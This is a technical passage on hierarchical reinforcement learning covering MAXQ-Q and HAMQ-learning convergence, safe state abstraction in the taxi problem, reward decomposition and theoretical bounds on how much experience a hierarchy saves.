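Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. The proof works upwards from the primitive actions. Once the policies of a subtask's children have settled, the parent's learning problem is fixed, and the usual convergence argument for Q-learning applies. A parent can start learning while its children are still changing, so the agent doesn't have to train the levels one after another.

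The theorem requires the same conditions on learning rates and exploration as Q-learning. It also requires that the stored values stay bounded and that the agent gradually shift to the choice with the highest estimated value, breaking ties in a fixed order. For example, a robot equally far from both doors does equally well within Exit by taking either, but the choice changes where Root continues from. Without a fixed order, several recursively optimal policies with different total rewards may exist, and the agent could keep switching between them.

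For tasks without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy that always makes the same choice in the same state has some chance of finishing the episode. The taxi problem violates this assumption, since a taxi that always tries Pickup on an empty square never finishes. Dietterich believed that the condition could be relaxed but had not verified it. His taxi experiments also used constant learning rates, which the theorem does not allow. So the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it does not cover those experiments or estimate how long learning takes.

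### Learning only at choice points

An agent running an abstract machine has a simpler learning rule, which Parr and Russell call HAMQ-learning. It keeps one table, with an entry for each choice at each choice point. Between choice points, the agent only keeps a running total of the reward, $r_c$, and of the discount, $\beta_c$. These start at 0 and 1. After each primitive action with reward $r$, the agent adds $\beta_c r$ to the total and multiplies $\beta_c$ by $\gamma$. When the machine reaches its next choice point, in environment state $s'$ and machine state $m'$, the agent updates the entry for its previous choice $a$:

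$$Q([s_c,m_c],a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q([s_c,m_c],a) + \alpha\bigl[r_c + \beta_c \max_{a'} Q([s',m'],a')\bigr]$$

It then resets the two totals.

In the taxi machine from the section on writing hierarchies, suppose the agent chooses North from the square below Red. The move earns a reward of −1, and the machine then performs Pickup automatically, which earns another −1. The next choice point is at Red with the passenger aboard, where the best value is 12, so the entry for North moves towards −2 + 12 = 10.

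The agent does not need to construct the reduced decision problem or know the transition probabilities. Parr and Russell proved that, with suitable exploration and learning rates, it converges to the best choice at every choice point, so its policy is hierarchically optimal. But its single entry of 10 combines four values that MAXQ stores separately (−1, 0, −1 and 12). Because the last value depends on the destination, the whole entry does too, so the agent keeps relearning the way to Red.

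A later refinement reduces how much the agent has to learn. One machine often calls another that offers a choice before the agent takes any primitive action. Bai and Russell (2017) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* that the environment doesn't change between the two choices and the reward is zero, so the value of the first choice equals the best value at the second. In their taxi program, when Root chooses Get, the next decision is normally which way to drive, so the agent can use the highest of the four directions' values as the value of Get.

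Their algorithm detects these internal transitions automatically by checking whether any primitive action has occurred since the last choice. It also records which tests the program made along the way. Here the only test is whether the taxi is already at the passenger's stand, so one observation covers every other square. The method learned faster than ordinary HAMQ-learning on the taxi problem and in a simulated soccer game. It saves the agent from learning certain values twice, but the remaining values still include all future reward.

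### Five conditions for leaving things out

Splitting the value function at first increases the number of values an agent must store. In the taxi problem, a flat agent needs 3,000 values and MAXQ needs 14,000: 3,000 for the rewards of the six primitive actions in 500 states, 1,000 for the two children of Root, 2,000 for the children of Get and Put, and 8,000 for Navigate, which has four moves, 500 states and four possible targets. The split helps only when the agent can drop features of the state from each part. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives five conditions under which dropping them is safe.

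**Subtask irrelevance** removes a feature from a whole subtask. Write the state as $(x,y)$, where $y$ holds the features to ignore. For every child $a$, the probabilities must separate:

$$P(x',y',N \mid x,y,a) = P(x',N \mid x,a)\,P(y' \mid y,a)$$

In words, $y$ must not affect what happens to $x$ or how long it takes. The rewards and pseudo-rewards must not depend on $y$ either. While the taxi is driving to Red, the passenger's position and destination don't affect the movement or its reward, so the agent can ignore both. That leaves 25 squares, four targets and four moves. The number of values for Navigate falls from 8,000 to 400, by far the largest reduction.

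**Leaf irrelevance** concerns only the expected reward of a primitive action. Every move earns −1, so one number per move is enough, even though the move's result depends on the taxi's location. Pickup and Putdown each need two numbers, one for legal attempts and one for illegal attempts. This reduces the number of stored rewards from 3,000 to 8.

**Result distribution irrelevance** applies when an action leads from many starting states to the same few end states. Wherever the taxi is when Root calls Get, it ends up at the passenger's stand with the passenger aboard. The reward after that depends only on the stand and the destination, so Root needs 16 completion values for Get instead of 500.

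**Termination** applies when finishing a child subtask always completes its parent successfully. Once Put has delivered the passenger, Root is also finished, so Root's completion value for Put is always zero.

Shielding removes the states in which a subtask cannot run. Put, for example, cannot run while the passenger is waiting. With shielding and termination together, Root stores no completion values for Put.

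The full count is as follows.

| Stored value | Without abstraction | With abstraction | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the four moves | 2,000 | 4 | the move |
| Reward for Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 | whether the action is legal |
| Finishing Navigate after a move | 8,000 | 400 | move, square and target |
| Finishing Get after Navigate | 500 | 4 | passenger's stand |
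| Finishing Get after Pickup | 500 | 100 | square and passenger's stand |
| Finishing Put after Navigate | 500 | 4 | destination |
| Finishing Put after Putdown | 500 | 100 | square and destination |
| Finishing Root after Get | 500 | 16 | passenger's stand and destination |
| Finishing Root after Put | 500 | 0 | nothing |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

The final total of 632 values is about a fifth of the flat agent's 3,000. Ignoring irrelevant parts of the state also means that every drive to Red improves the same values, whether the taxi is collecting or delivering a passenger. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ-Q learned faster than flat Q-learning when it used these abstractions and more slowly when it didn't.

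Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q still converges to a recursively optimal policy under the five conditions. Exploration within a subtask must also depend only on the parts of the state that the subtask uses. For example, if Navigate ignores the passenger, the agent must not choose its exploratory moves by counting its visits to each full state, passenger included. The earlier feudal method also ignored parts of the state, but without such conditions, so the lower levels could lack information they needed.

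### Fewer actions, fewer things to know

The saving in Navigate depends on which actions it permits. Under Dietterich's test, a feature is irrelevant to a subtask if it does not affect any primitive action below the subtask, or any termination condition or pseudo-reward on the way down to those actions. The passenger is irrelevant to Navigate because Navigate contains only moves, which work the same way with or without a passenger.

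If the designer added Pickup to Navigate, the test would fail, because the reward for a Pickup depends on where the passenger is. The agent would have to relearn how to drive for each of the passenger's five possible places. With five actions, 25 squares and four targets, Navigate would need 2,500 values instead of 400.

Guards can also save storage. If the designer limits Pickup and Putdown to the right squares, each action always ends its subtask, so the termination condition removes the need to store the two actions' 200 completion values. The two stored penalties for illegal attempts are no longer needed either, and the total number of stored values falls from 632 to 430.

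But a guard can also make a subtask depend on a feature it could otherwise ignore. If the designer forbids the taxi to cross the centre square with a passenger aboard, Navigate's state must include whether the taxi is carrying one, which roughly doubles its table to 800 values. A safety rule that depends only on features the subtask already uses avoids this growth. If the designer forgets to add the new feature, Navigate will either break the rule or also avoid the square when the taxi is empty.

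### Why discounting gets in the way

Result distribution irrelevance requires that time have no effect beyond the −1 for each action. With a discount factor, the completion value for Get also depends on how long Get takes. Suppose the delivery is worth 10 points when Get ends and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start of the call, the delivery is worth 8.1 points if Get takes two steps, but only 3.5 if it takes ten. The taxi ends up in the same place both times, but the agent has to store a different value for each starting square. Dietterich concluded that this condition is rarely useful in discounted problems, which makes MAXQ less effective for them.

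Hengst (2007), in *Safe State Abstraction and Reusable Continuing Subtasks in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem by representing a discounted value with two completion functions. In the taxi task, for example, the agent could store the average discount during Get, which depends on the taxi's square and the passenger's stand (100 values), separately from the value of what follows, which depends on the stand and the destination (16 values). Multiplying the two gives the completion value, so the agent would store 116 numbers instead of 400. Hengst's result extends abstraction to tasks that never end, including one in which the best policy requires a subtask to run forever.

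### Problems with little to ignore

The taxi problem suits MAXQ unusually well. In Kaelbling's 10 by 10 grid with 12 landmarks, a flat agent needs 40,000 values because any square can be the goal. Dietterich calculated that a MAXQ hierarchy needs 12,760 when moves are noisy, and that safe abstraction lowers this only to 12,361. Nearly all of the saving comes from the hierarchy, since the agent learns to reach each landmark only from nearby squares. If moves are never noisy, a drive to a landmark always ends there, and the count falls to 6,171. Noisy moves can take the agent out of the area around the landmark, which ends the subtask somewhere else. Kaelbling's method ignored this, which saves storage but makes the values approximate.

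Parr's maze has essentially no irrelevant features, because the agent's position matters everywhere. After training, the MAXQ agent had stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for a flat agent and 4,300 for Parr's method. MAXQ-Q still learned faster than flat Q-learning, so storing more values does not always mean slower learning.

A feature that is irrelevant within a subtask may still matter to the task as a whole. Exit can ignore the goal's location only because its pseudo-rewards do not depend on it. Dietterich suggests adjusting those pseudo-rewards during training. Each time Exit ends, the agent moves the pseudo-reward for that door towards Root's value for being there. If Exit ignores the goal's location, it learns an average of these values across goal locations. Suppose the goal is equally often two moves from the upper door and six from the lower, or the reverse. Both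 doors then average −4, so Exit takes the nearer one, which is the best it can do without using the goal's location.

He also suggests monitoring how much these values change. Here they vary between −2 and −6 for the same door, a sign to the designer that Exit is missing something important. The agent could learn quickly with a coarse abstraction, then use the result as a starting point for a finer one.

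Andre and Russell (2002) tried to avoid this trade-off in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* by developing abstractions that preserve hierarchical optimality. They tested these on two variants of the taxi problem, where the agent could also carry skills from one problem to another. Marthi and colleagues continued that work with the exit values passed from parent to child, described in the previous section. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), what each MAXQ subtask may ignore still has to be chosen outside the learning process.

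### Assigning a penalty to the right level

The fuel version of the taxi problem shows how a sensible abstraction can fail. Leaving fuel out of Navigate seems natural because the best route to Red doesn't depend on the fuel level, and Root can decide when to refuel.

However, the reward of −20 for running out of fuel arrives during a move. If Navigate ignores fuel, its values can't predict when this will happen, because the same move from the same square usually earns −1. If one eastward move in 100 uses up the last unit of fuel, the stored reward for East will settle around −1.19, so going east looks slightly worse everywhere, even with a full tank. Root can learn that calling Get with little fuel loses the delivery reward, since the episode ends before the delivery, but it can't learn when to expect the −20, which is averaged into the reward for moves.

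Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. Fuel does not meet the formal condition for subtask irrelevance because the reward for a move depends on it. The agent could learn separate values for each fuel level, but a ten-unit tank has 11 possible levels, so Navigate would need 4,400 values instead of 400.

His remedy is for the designer to divide the reward among the levels:

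$$R(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i R(i, s' \mid s,a)$$

Each term is the part of the reward assigned to subtask $i$. The −1 for each move stays with that move, and the −20 is assigned to Root. MAXQ-Q then adds each subtask's share to that subtask's updates. Navigate can still ignore fuel, while Root, which takes fuel into account, learns that calling Get with a nearly empty tank leads to low reward.

When the fuel runs out, the episode ends in the middle of a drive. If Navigate's update then counts the remaining distance as zero, running out of fuel will look like a quick way to finish. The update should instead use the value of the square the taxi has reached, as if the drive were continuing.

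Dietterich found it straightforward to divide the reward in all the problems he studied, but left open how an agent could do it automatically. The designer has to give each penalty to a subtask that has the relevant information and can prevent the bad outcome. Root is the right place for the fuel penalty if refuelling in time is the only way to avoid running out. But suppose the taxi can choose between a fast road and a slower one that uses less fuel. It should take the slower road when its tank is low, but Root cannot make that choice. Navigate would need to know the fuel level and receive part of the penalty, or the designer would have to write a separate fuel-saving version of Navigate for Root's children to call.

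## Predicting whether the hierarchy will reduce the experience needed

Before training, a designer can estimate whether a hierarchy will reduce the experience an agent needs. Theorists measure this reduction using regret or sample complexity. Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy that performs within a stated margin of the best one.

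### When a flat agent catches up

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, separated the cost of learning from the cost of the restriction. They consider tasks that never end, in which the agent tries to earn the highest average reward per step. Write $\rho^*$ for the highest average that any policy can reach, and $\rho^*_O$ for the highest average that a policy can reach using only a given set of options. If the agent has made $n$ choices among the options, and these took $T$ steps in total, then

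$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_O(n) + T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

The left side compares the agent with the best policy of any kind, while $\text{Regret}_O$ compares it with the best policy that uses only the options. The last term is how much less reward the best options-only policy earns than the best policy of any kind. It keeps growing at the same rate because more training cannot close the gap between those two policies.

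As an invented example, suppose a flat agent's regret after $T$ steps is $50\sqrt{T}$. A hierarchical agent learns faster, so its $\text{Regret}_O$ is only $10\sqrt{T}$, but it loses 0.02 points per step because of the hierarchy.

| Steps | Flat agent's regret | Hierarchical agent: learning | Hierarchical agent: gap | Hierarchical agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
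| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 16,000,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 320,000 | 360,000 |

The flat agent catches up after 4 million steps. In general, if the two learning costs are $c_f\sqrt{T}$ and $c_h\sqrt{T}$ and the gap is $g$ points per step, the totals are equal at

$$T = \left(\frac{c_f - c_h}{g}\right)^2$$

Halving the gap therefore makes the hierarchical agent's lead last four times as long, which is a reason to correct the end-state values or let the agent reselect its subtasks. The lead is largest at a quarter of the break-even time, here 1 million steps. After that, the flat agent earns more per step and starts to catch up. In the basic taxi problem the gap is zero, so a hierarchical agent that learns faster stays ahead.

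### Fewer decisions

To use the identity, a designer needs an estimate of $\text{Regret}_O$. Fruit and Lazaric bounded it for an algorithm that receives finished options and learns only when to use them. The bound depends on the diameter, which is the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, if it takes the quickest route. Write $D$ for the diameter with primitive actions, $D_O$ for the diameter with options, $S$ for the number of states and $T_{\max}$ for the longest time an option can run. Leaving out constants, the bound with options divided by the bound without them is at most

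$$\frac{D_O\sqrt{S} + T_{\max}}{D\sqrt{S}} \sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}$$

This assumes that the options still allow an optimal policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that every option has a maximum duration. The saving comes from the square root. If options last nine steps on average, the agent makes a ninth as many decisions, and the square root is one third. The fraction in front can reduce this saving, because options can make some states harder to reach.

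Fruit and Lazaric's example is a square grid with $d$ squares on each side. The agent earns a reward at a target square and then restarts at a random one. Each option moves the agent in one direction for up to $m$ steps and may stop after any of them. For a grid of 100 by 100, their formula gives a ratio of about 0.64 when $m$ is 7 and about 1.45 when $m$ is 30, so the shorter options should cut regret by about a third and the longer ones should increase it. In their simulations, regret also fell at first as the options got longer, then rose until it exceeded the regret of an agent without options.

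The agent in this example has the same number of states and choices with or without options, so it saves experience only by exploring differently. That saving depends on being able to stop an option early. If every option moves exactly $m$ steps, the best policy is still available, but the agent may be unable to reach a neighbouring square without waiting for a random restart. The diameter becomes about $m^2$ times larger, and no value of $m$ meets Fruit and Lazaric's condition for a saving. A designer who checks only that the hierarchy allows the best policy could therefore still make that policy harder to learn.

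The assumption about durations is also restrictive. If moves sometimes slip, an option can return to a square it has already visited, so its duration has no upper limit. Fruit and Lazaric's bound with options then eventually exceeds the bound without them. They left open whether this is a weakness of options or a flaw in the proof technique.

In *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024) obtained a similar result for episodic tasks. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ primitive actions, the flat bound grows with $H\sqrt{SAKH}$. With $O$ options already learned and an average of $d$ decisions per episode, it grows with $H\sqrt{SOKd}$. In ten-step taxi journeys with Get and Put already learned, the agent chooses between 2 options twice per episode instead of among 6 actions ten times, so the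 bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{60/4}$, or about 3.9. But this simple form of the bound holds only when $K$ is at least $H^4S^3Od$, which is 5 trillion episodes for the taxi's 500 states.

Usually the agent has to learn the options as well. Drappo and colleagues' method alternates between the levels, keeping one fixed while the other learns, and doubles the number of episodes at each stage. If no option lasts longer than $H_O$ steps, its regret grows with

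$$C_L\,H\sqrt{SOKd} + C_H\,H_O\sqrt{OSAKH_O}$$

The first term covers learning to choose among options, and the second covers learning what each option does. Short options keep the second term small. The coefficients $C_L$ and $C_H$ reflect how much a policy at one level can affect learning at the other, and they are hard for a designer to estimate.

### Repeated subproblems with few exits

In a building with many identical rooms, an agent can need less experience for a different reason: once it has learned to cross one room, it can cross them all. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) divide the states of a problem into regions. Two regions are equivalent if their states can be matched up so that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same. Let $K$ now be the number of different kinds of region, and $M$ the number of states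 in the largest region, including the states just outside its exits. The agent knows the division and which regions are equivalent, but not how any region works.

Their agent uses posterior sampling. Before each episode, it draws one model at random from those that fit its experience so far, in proportion to their probability, and follows the best policy for that model. With exact planning, its expected regret over $T$ episodes grows with

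$$H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K A T}$$

where $H$ is the expected length of an episode. The earlier bound for an agent without this knowledge has the number of states, $S$, in place of $M\sqrt{K}$.

A building with 100 rooms, each with 25 squares and four exits, has 2,500 states, and $M$ is 29. If all the rooms are alike, $M\sqrt{K}$ is 29 and the bound is 86 times smaller. With four kinds of room, it is 43 times smaller. Even if every room is different, it is 8.6 times smaller, because the agent has to consider only nearby squares as possible results of a move. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so a bound 86 times smaller means reaching the same average regret per episode in about 7,400 times fewer episodes.

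The number of exits doesn't appear in this bound, but it affects how much computation the agent needs. Wen and colleagues solve each kind of region for several sets of exit values, which play the same role as pseudo-rewards, and then plan only over the exit states. With four sets of values for the identical rooms and 400 exit states in the building, the method needs about 38 times less computation than planning over every square, according to their formula. The method may miss the best policy, in which case the regret gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, like the gap in Fruit and Lazaric's identity.

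With exact planning, the agent saves all this experience without giving up any actions. It can follow any policy, including ones that no hierarchy of subtasks would allow. The saving in a building like this therefore comes from knowing that the rooms are alike rather than from the permitted sets.

### Learning both levels at once

In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (July 2026), Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues give what they believe is the first explicit bound on sample complexity for an agent that learns subtasks while also learning to choose among them. The agent collects episodes until it can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. "Best" here means roughly recursively optimal, so the gap to the best flat policy remains.

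A state in their framework consists of a high-level state, such as the room, and a position within it. All subtasks have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their local rewards. The designer also supplies a map that gives the next full state when a subtask ends, including which room lies behind each door.

The algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, keeps one record of how often each action in each position led to each next position. It uses this record to calculate an optimistic policy for every subtask and a limit on its prediction error. It then calculates the high-level transitions by following each subtask's policy through the estimated model. The agent doesn't need to learn separately what happens when it leaves room 57 by the left door, since the model of a room and the map determine it.

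This works only if improving a subtask also improves the agent's picture of where that subtask ends. Jonsson and colleagues therefore impose two conditions. For a subtask policy $\pi$ and a best policy $\pi^*$ for the same subtask, let $P_\pi(s')$ be the probability of ending in state $s'$, $V_\pi$ the expected local reward, and $W_\pi$ the expected reward under the original task. For every starting state,

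$$\sum_{s'} \bigl|P_\pi(s') - P_{\pi^*}(s')\bigr| \le 2\,\bigl|V_\pi - V_{\pi^*}\bigr|$$

$$\bigl|W_\pi - W_{\pi^*}\bigr| \le \bigl|V_\pi - V_{\pi^*}\bigr|$$

A policy that is nearly optimal for the subtask must end in nearly the same places, with nearly the same probabilities, and collect nearly the same reward for the whole task.

A subtask that earns 1 for reaching a particular door meets the first condition if the best policy always gets there. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time loses 0.1 in local reward, and its distribution of end states differs from the best policy's by 0.2, which is the limit. But if another door earns 0.99, a policy that always takes that door loses only 0.01, while its distribution of end states differs by 2, the largest possible amount. Exit in the two-room maze has the same problem when the robot is equally far from both doors.

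The conditions can also fail when even the best policy sometimes misses its door, because a policy that wanders off once success has become impossible earns almost as much but ends somewhere else. In all the examples known to satisfy the conditions, each subtask's best policy is certain to end in one particular state. This favours subtasks like Navigate, which has one target, over those like Exit, which has two acceptable doors.

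Let $S_h$ be the number of high-level states, $S_l$ the number of positions within a subtask, $H_h$ the number of subtasks per episode and $H_l$ the number of steps per subtask. The table shows how the bounds grow, ignoring constants and logarithms, when the agent must be very sure of its answer. In a sparse-reward problem, the agent can collect at most 1 point per episode, and the same limit applies within each subtask.

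| Problem | Flat algorithm | HBPI-UCRL |
|---|---|---|
| General | $S_h S_l A H_h^4 H_l^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $S_l A H_h^4 H_l^6/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sparse reward | $S_h S_l A H_h^2 H_l^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $S_l A H_h^2 H_l^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

With sparse rewards, the hierarchy removes a factor of $S_h$ from the bound. In general problems it also adds a factor of $H_l^2$, so the bound is smaller only if $S_h$ is greater than $H_l^2$. With ten-step subtasks, there would have to be more than 100 rooms.

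Jonsson and colleagues illustrate the framework with four rooms containing treasures and a goal. Each subtask is to reach either the goal or a room's left, right, top or bottom exit. Without the treasures, the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the problem is sparse and the hierarchy makes the bound four times smaller. The general bounds apply when there are treasures, and the hierarchy would then help only if each subtask lasted a single step.

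Constants in the bounds can easily outweigh a factor of four. In the proof for sparse rewards, the leading constant is 4,665,600 for HBPI-UCRL, while the matching steps for the flat algorithm give 576. Taken literally, the hierarchy's bound is smaller only with more than about 8,100 rooms. These constants are very loose, and Jonsson and colleagues removed some of them from HBPI-UCRL for their experiments.

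In those experiments, with rooms of 3 by 3 squares and no treasures, HBPI-UCRL's stopping time grew with the square root of the number of rooms, up to 324 rooms, because larger buildings need longer episodes. The flat algorithm stopped sooner when there were only a few rooms, but its stopping time grew much faster, and its runs became too slow beyond 100 rooms. In a building of 25 rooms, the flat algorithm explored every room about equally until it found the goal, while HBPI-UCRL explored the first room thoroughly and then headed more directly for the goal. HBPI-UCRL took longer when the time limit for subtasks was much too long. The tests used only three random seeds.

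### A lower bound that seems to contradict this

HBPI-UCRL's bound is an upper bound, a number of episodes that is always enough. A lower bound is a number that no algorithm can beat on every problem in a class. In 2023, Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound for agents whose high-level policy chooses subgoals for a low-level policy. With $A_h$ subgoals, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is at least

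$$\max\left(\frac{S_l A_h A H_l^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{S_h A_h H_h^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The lower bound's first term is for learning to reach subgoals, and its second is for learning to choose them. The second term grows with the number of high-level states, but HBPI-UCRL's bound doesn't depend on that number. For rooms with 25 positions, four moves, four subgoals and ten-step subtasks, the lower bound exceeds HBPI-UCRL's sparse-reward bound when there are more than 2,500 rooms, so the two bounds can't both hold for the same class of problems.

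Jonsson and colleagues attribute the conflict to different assumptions. Robert and colleagues obtain the second term by assuming that the low-level policy is already optimal and treating the high level as an ordinary decision problem with unknown transitions. Their agent must learn from experience which room each door leads to, whereas HBPI-UCRL gets this from the map. According to Jonsson and colleagues, the first term has an extra factor of $A_h$ because Robert and colleagues do not assume that all subtasks share the same transition probabilities.

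The explanation about the map is convincing, because an agent without one has to try each room's doors to learn where they lead, so the experience it needs grows with the number of rooms. A map makes this exploration unnecessary, but HBPI-UCRL's bound holds only for an agent that has one, not for a robot exploring an unfamiliar building.

The two papers also define sample complexity differently. Robert and colleagues count the episodes in which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best flat policy, whereas Jonsson and colleagues count the episodes until the agent stops and returns a policy close to the best hierarchical one. The difference doesn't resolve the conflict, since Jonsson and colleagues accept that the lower bound applies to their definition too. But it matters to a designer because, if the best hierarchical policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the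 best flat one, Robert and colleagues' count has no limit.

Robert and colleagues advise designers to divide the difficulty evenly between the levels, because their bound depends only on the larger of the low-level and high-level terms. In the building of 100 rooms, with ten-step subtasks and 20 subtasks per episode, the low-level term is $40{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ and the high-level term is $160{,}000/\varepsilon^2$, so making the rooms simpler would not lower the bound, but merging them into fewer, larger ones might. Both terms are proportional to the number of subgoals, so doubling that number doubles the bound.

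The corresponding lower bound for a flat agent in this building is $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, or 400 million divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The hierarchy could therefore reduce the experience needed by a factor of up to 2,500, but this is not guaranteed, because Robert and colleagues did not know of an algorithm that reaches their bound.

### Where a known hierarchy avoids an exponential cost

In theory, a hierarchy saves the most experience when the agent has already learned it on related tasks. In *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021), the tasks share regions that always work the same way, but what happens at a region's exits changes from task to task. An agent can therefore learn in earlier tasks how to reach the exits and use those skills in a new one.

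Their example is a tree of left-or-right choices that is $W$ levels deep. At the end of every branch, the agent reaches a gate with probability one half and otherwise falls into a trap. A single action at the end of one branch has a slightly higher chance of reaching the gate. At the gate, one of two exits leads to the reward, and the correct exit changes between tasks. An agent that knows the hierarchy already knows the best branch and has to learn only which exit to take. Over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, its regret grows with $H\sqrt{N}$. For any agent without this knowledge, at least one group of tasks in the family makes the regret at least

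$$2^{W/2}\,H\sqrt{N}$$

up to a constant. For a tree with 20 levels, the extra factor is 1,024. To reach the same average regret per episode, the agent would need about a million times as many episodes.

The tree has about $2^W$ states, so the extra factor is roughly the square root of the number of states. An agent also has to explore the tree at some point to learn the hierarchy, and Chua and colleagues' comparison leaves out the experience this takes. Their bound on the experience needed for the earlier tasks grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which is exponential in the depth of this tree. The hierarchy therefore reduces the total experience needed only if the agent can use it on enough later tasks.

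### Perfect subtasks that lose half the reward

Chua and colleagues also show how a hierarchy can fail even when every subtask policy is perfect. In one example, an agent moves along a chain of states, each with its own side exit. At each state, one action has a one-half chance of taking the agent to the side exit, where it earns 1 point per step for the rest of the episode. Otherwise, the agent moves to the next state. The best policy tries each exit in turn until it reaches one. It loses only about 1 point on average, so it earns about 99 in a 100-step episode.

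A hierarchical agent must choose one exit and keep to it. If it misses the first exit, it must travel to the end of the chain and start again, so it earns only about 50. The loss grows in proportion to the episode's length, and training the subtasks better does not help. If the agent could choose a new subtask after each step, it would aim for the next exit.

In another example, the subtasks take a fixed time. Two exits are each half an episode away by a reliable route, but a shortcut takes the agent to one of them at random within two steps. Both exits are equally good for the task, so the best policy takes the shortcut. But when the agent's subtask is to reach one particular exit, it avoids the shortcut, which leads to the wrong exit half the time. The hierarchical agent again loses about half the reward.

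From these examples, Chua and colleagues concluded that the loss stays small when the time a subtask takes varies little and the average time its best policy needs is close to the shortest time in which success is possible. The taxi meets both conditions when moves never fail. If passengers were waiting at two stands and the taxi could serve either, a designer could avoid the problem in the second example by defining a subtask that ends at whichever stand the taxi reaches first. However, that subtask would have two possible end states, which might violate Jonsson and colleagues' conditions.

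### What to estimate before building a hierarchy

A designer can estimate most of the quantities in these results from a rough description of the task. The table gives these estimates for the basic taxi problem, using the ten-step journey to Blue as a typical episode.

| Quantity | Basic taxi problem | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by the best allowed policy | none | a gap that is large compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$, for an agent that will run for $T$ steps |
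| Decisions per episode | 2 at the top level, 10 for a flat agent | options so short that the agent chooses at almost every step |
| Different subproblems, and how often each recurs | 4 drives, each needed in 5 situations | subproblems that each occur only once |
| Number of subgoals | 4 stands | many subgoals that serve the same purpose |
| End states of each subtask | 1 from any starting state | several endings that score almost the same |
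| Variation in a trained subtask's duration | none | long delays after a missed target |
| Knowledge of what follows each ending | complete | unknown connections between regions |
| Subtasks the agent has already learned | none | a long training period for use in only one task |

The gap is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the best flat policy, which nobody knows yet. A designer can get a rough estimate by solving a small version of the task with and without the hierarchy.

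These estimates are better for comparing designs than for forecasting the length of a training run. The bounds describe the hardest problem of a given size, and most problems are easier. Dividing one upper bound by another also doesn't prove that the agent with the smaller bound will learn faster on a particular task. In Jonsson and colleagues' experiments with few rooms, HBPI-UCRL needed fewer episodes than the flat algorithm to find a good enough policy, but took longer to guarantee that the policy was good enough.

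## Measuring the saving in experiments

A designer has to run an experiment to find out how much experience a hierarchy saves on a particular task. The result can be hard to interpret because a hierarchical agent differs from a flat one in several ways at once. It has fewer actions to choose from, its actions last longer, it may ignore parts of the state, and it explores different places.

### What a fair test needs

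Comparing a hierarchical agent with a flat one shows whether the whole package helps. To find out which part helps, the designer also has to test agents that have only some of the parts. For the taxi problem, these could be:

| Agent | What a comparison with the flat agent tests |
|---|---|
| Flat agent with an action mask taken from the hierarchy | fewer actions |
| Flat agent that can also call Navigate, with no actions removed | longer actions |
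| Flat agent that ignores the same features of the state | state abstraction |
| Flat policy learned from the hierarchical agent's records | exploration |

The designer should also remove each part from the full hierarchy in turn, because one part may help only when another is present.

All the agents should learn from the same number of primitive actions. For the journey to Blue, counting top-level decisions instead would show a fivefold saving even if both agents needed the same number of moves. Counting episodes can also mislead, because an untrained taxi can wander for thousands of moves in one episode.

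The designer should tune the flat agent as much as the hierarchical one and run each several times with different random seeds, because results can vary widely between runs, as Liu and Jing's did. The designer should also report reward during training and at the end, because an agent that leads early may later fall behind.

Measurements of the saving should also account for what the designer knew in advance. Butbaia and colleagues gave some flat agents part of the hierarchical agent's knowledge by starting them from random spines. On five-letter words, the best of these flat agents found a solution about once in 440,000 interactions, compared with once in 11 for the hierarchical agent, so starting from spines was not enough to close the gap. But an untrained version of the hierarchical agent, which built spines from randomly chosen permitted actions, also outperformed the flat learners. Much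 of the advantage therefore came from the masks and the hand-written search rather than from learning. The total experience counted should also include what Butbaia and colleagues used to train ordinary agents to discover the spines.

### The 1997 maze experiment

Parr and Russell made an early comparison of this kind in 1997, using their maze of about 3,600 states. They first tested planning, in which the program already knows the transition probabilities and rewards. A standard planning method took 4,544 seconds to find the optimal policy for the original maze and 185 seconds to find the best policy that their abstract machines allowed. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, with code they described as rather underoptimized. The planning step alone was therefore about 25 times as fast, and the whole process about four times as fast.

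This saving came from having fewer choice points, which is the combined effect of fewer actions and longer ones. It cannot be explained by exploration, because a planner does not explore, or by state abstraction, because every choice point still included the robot's full position.

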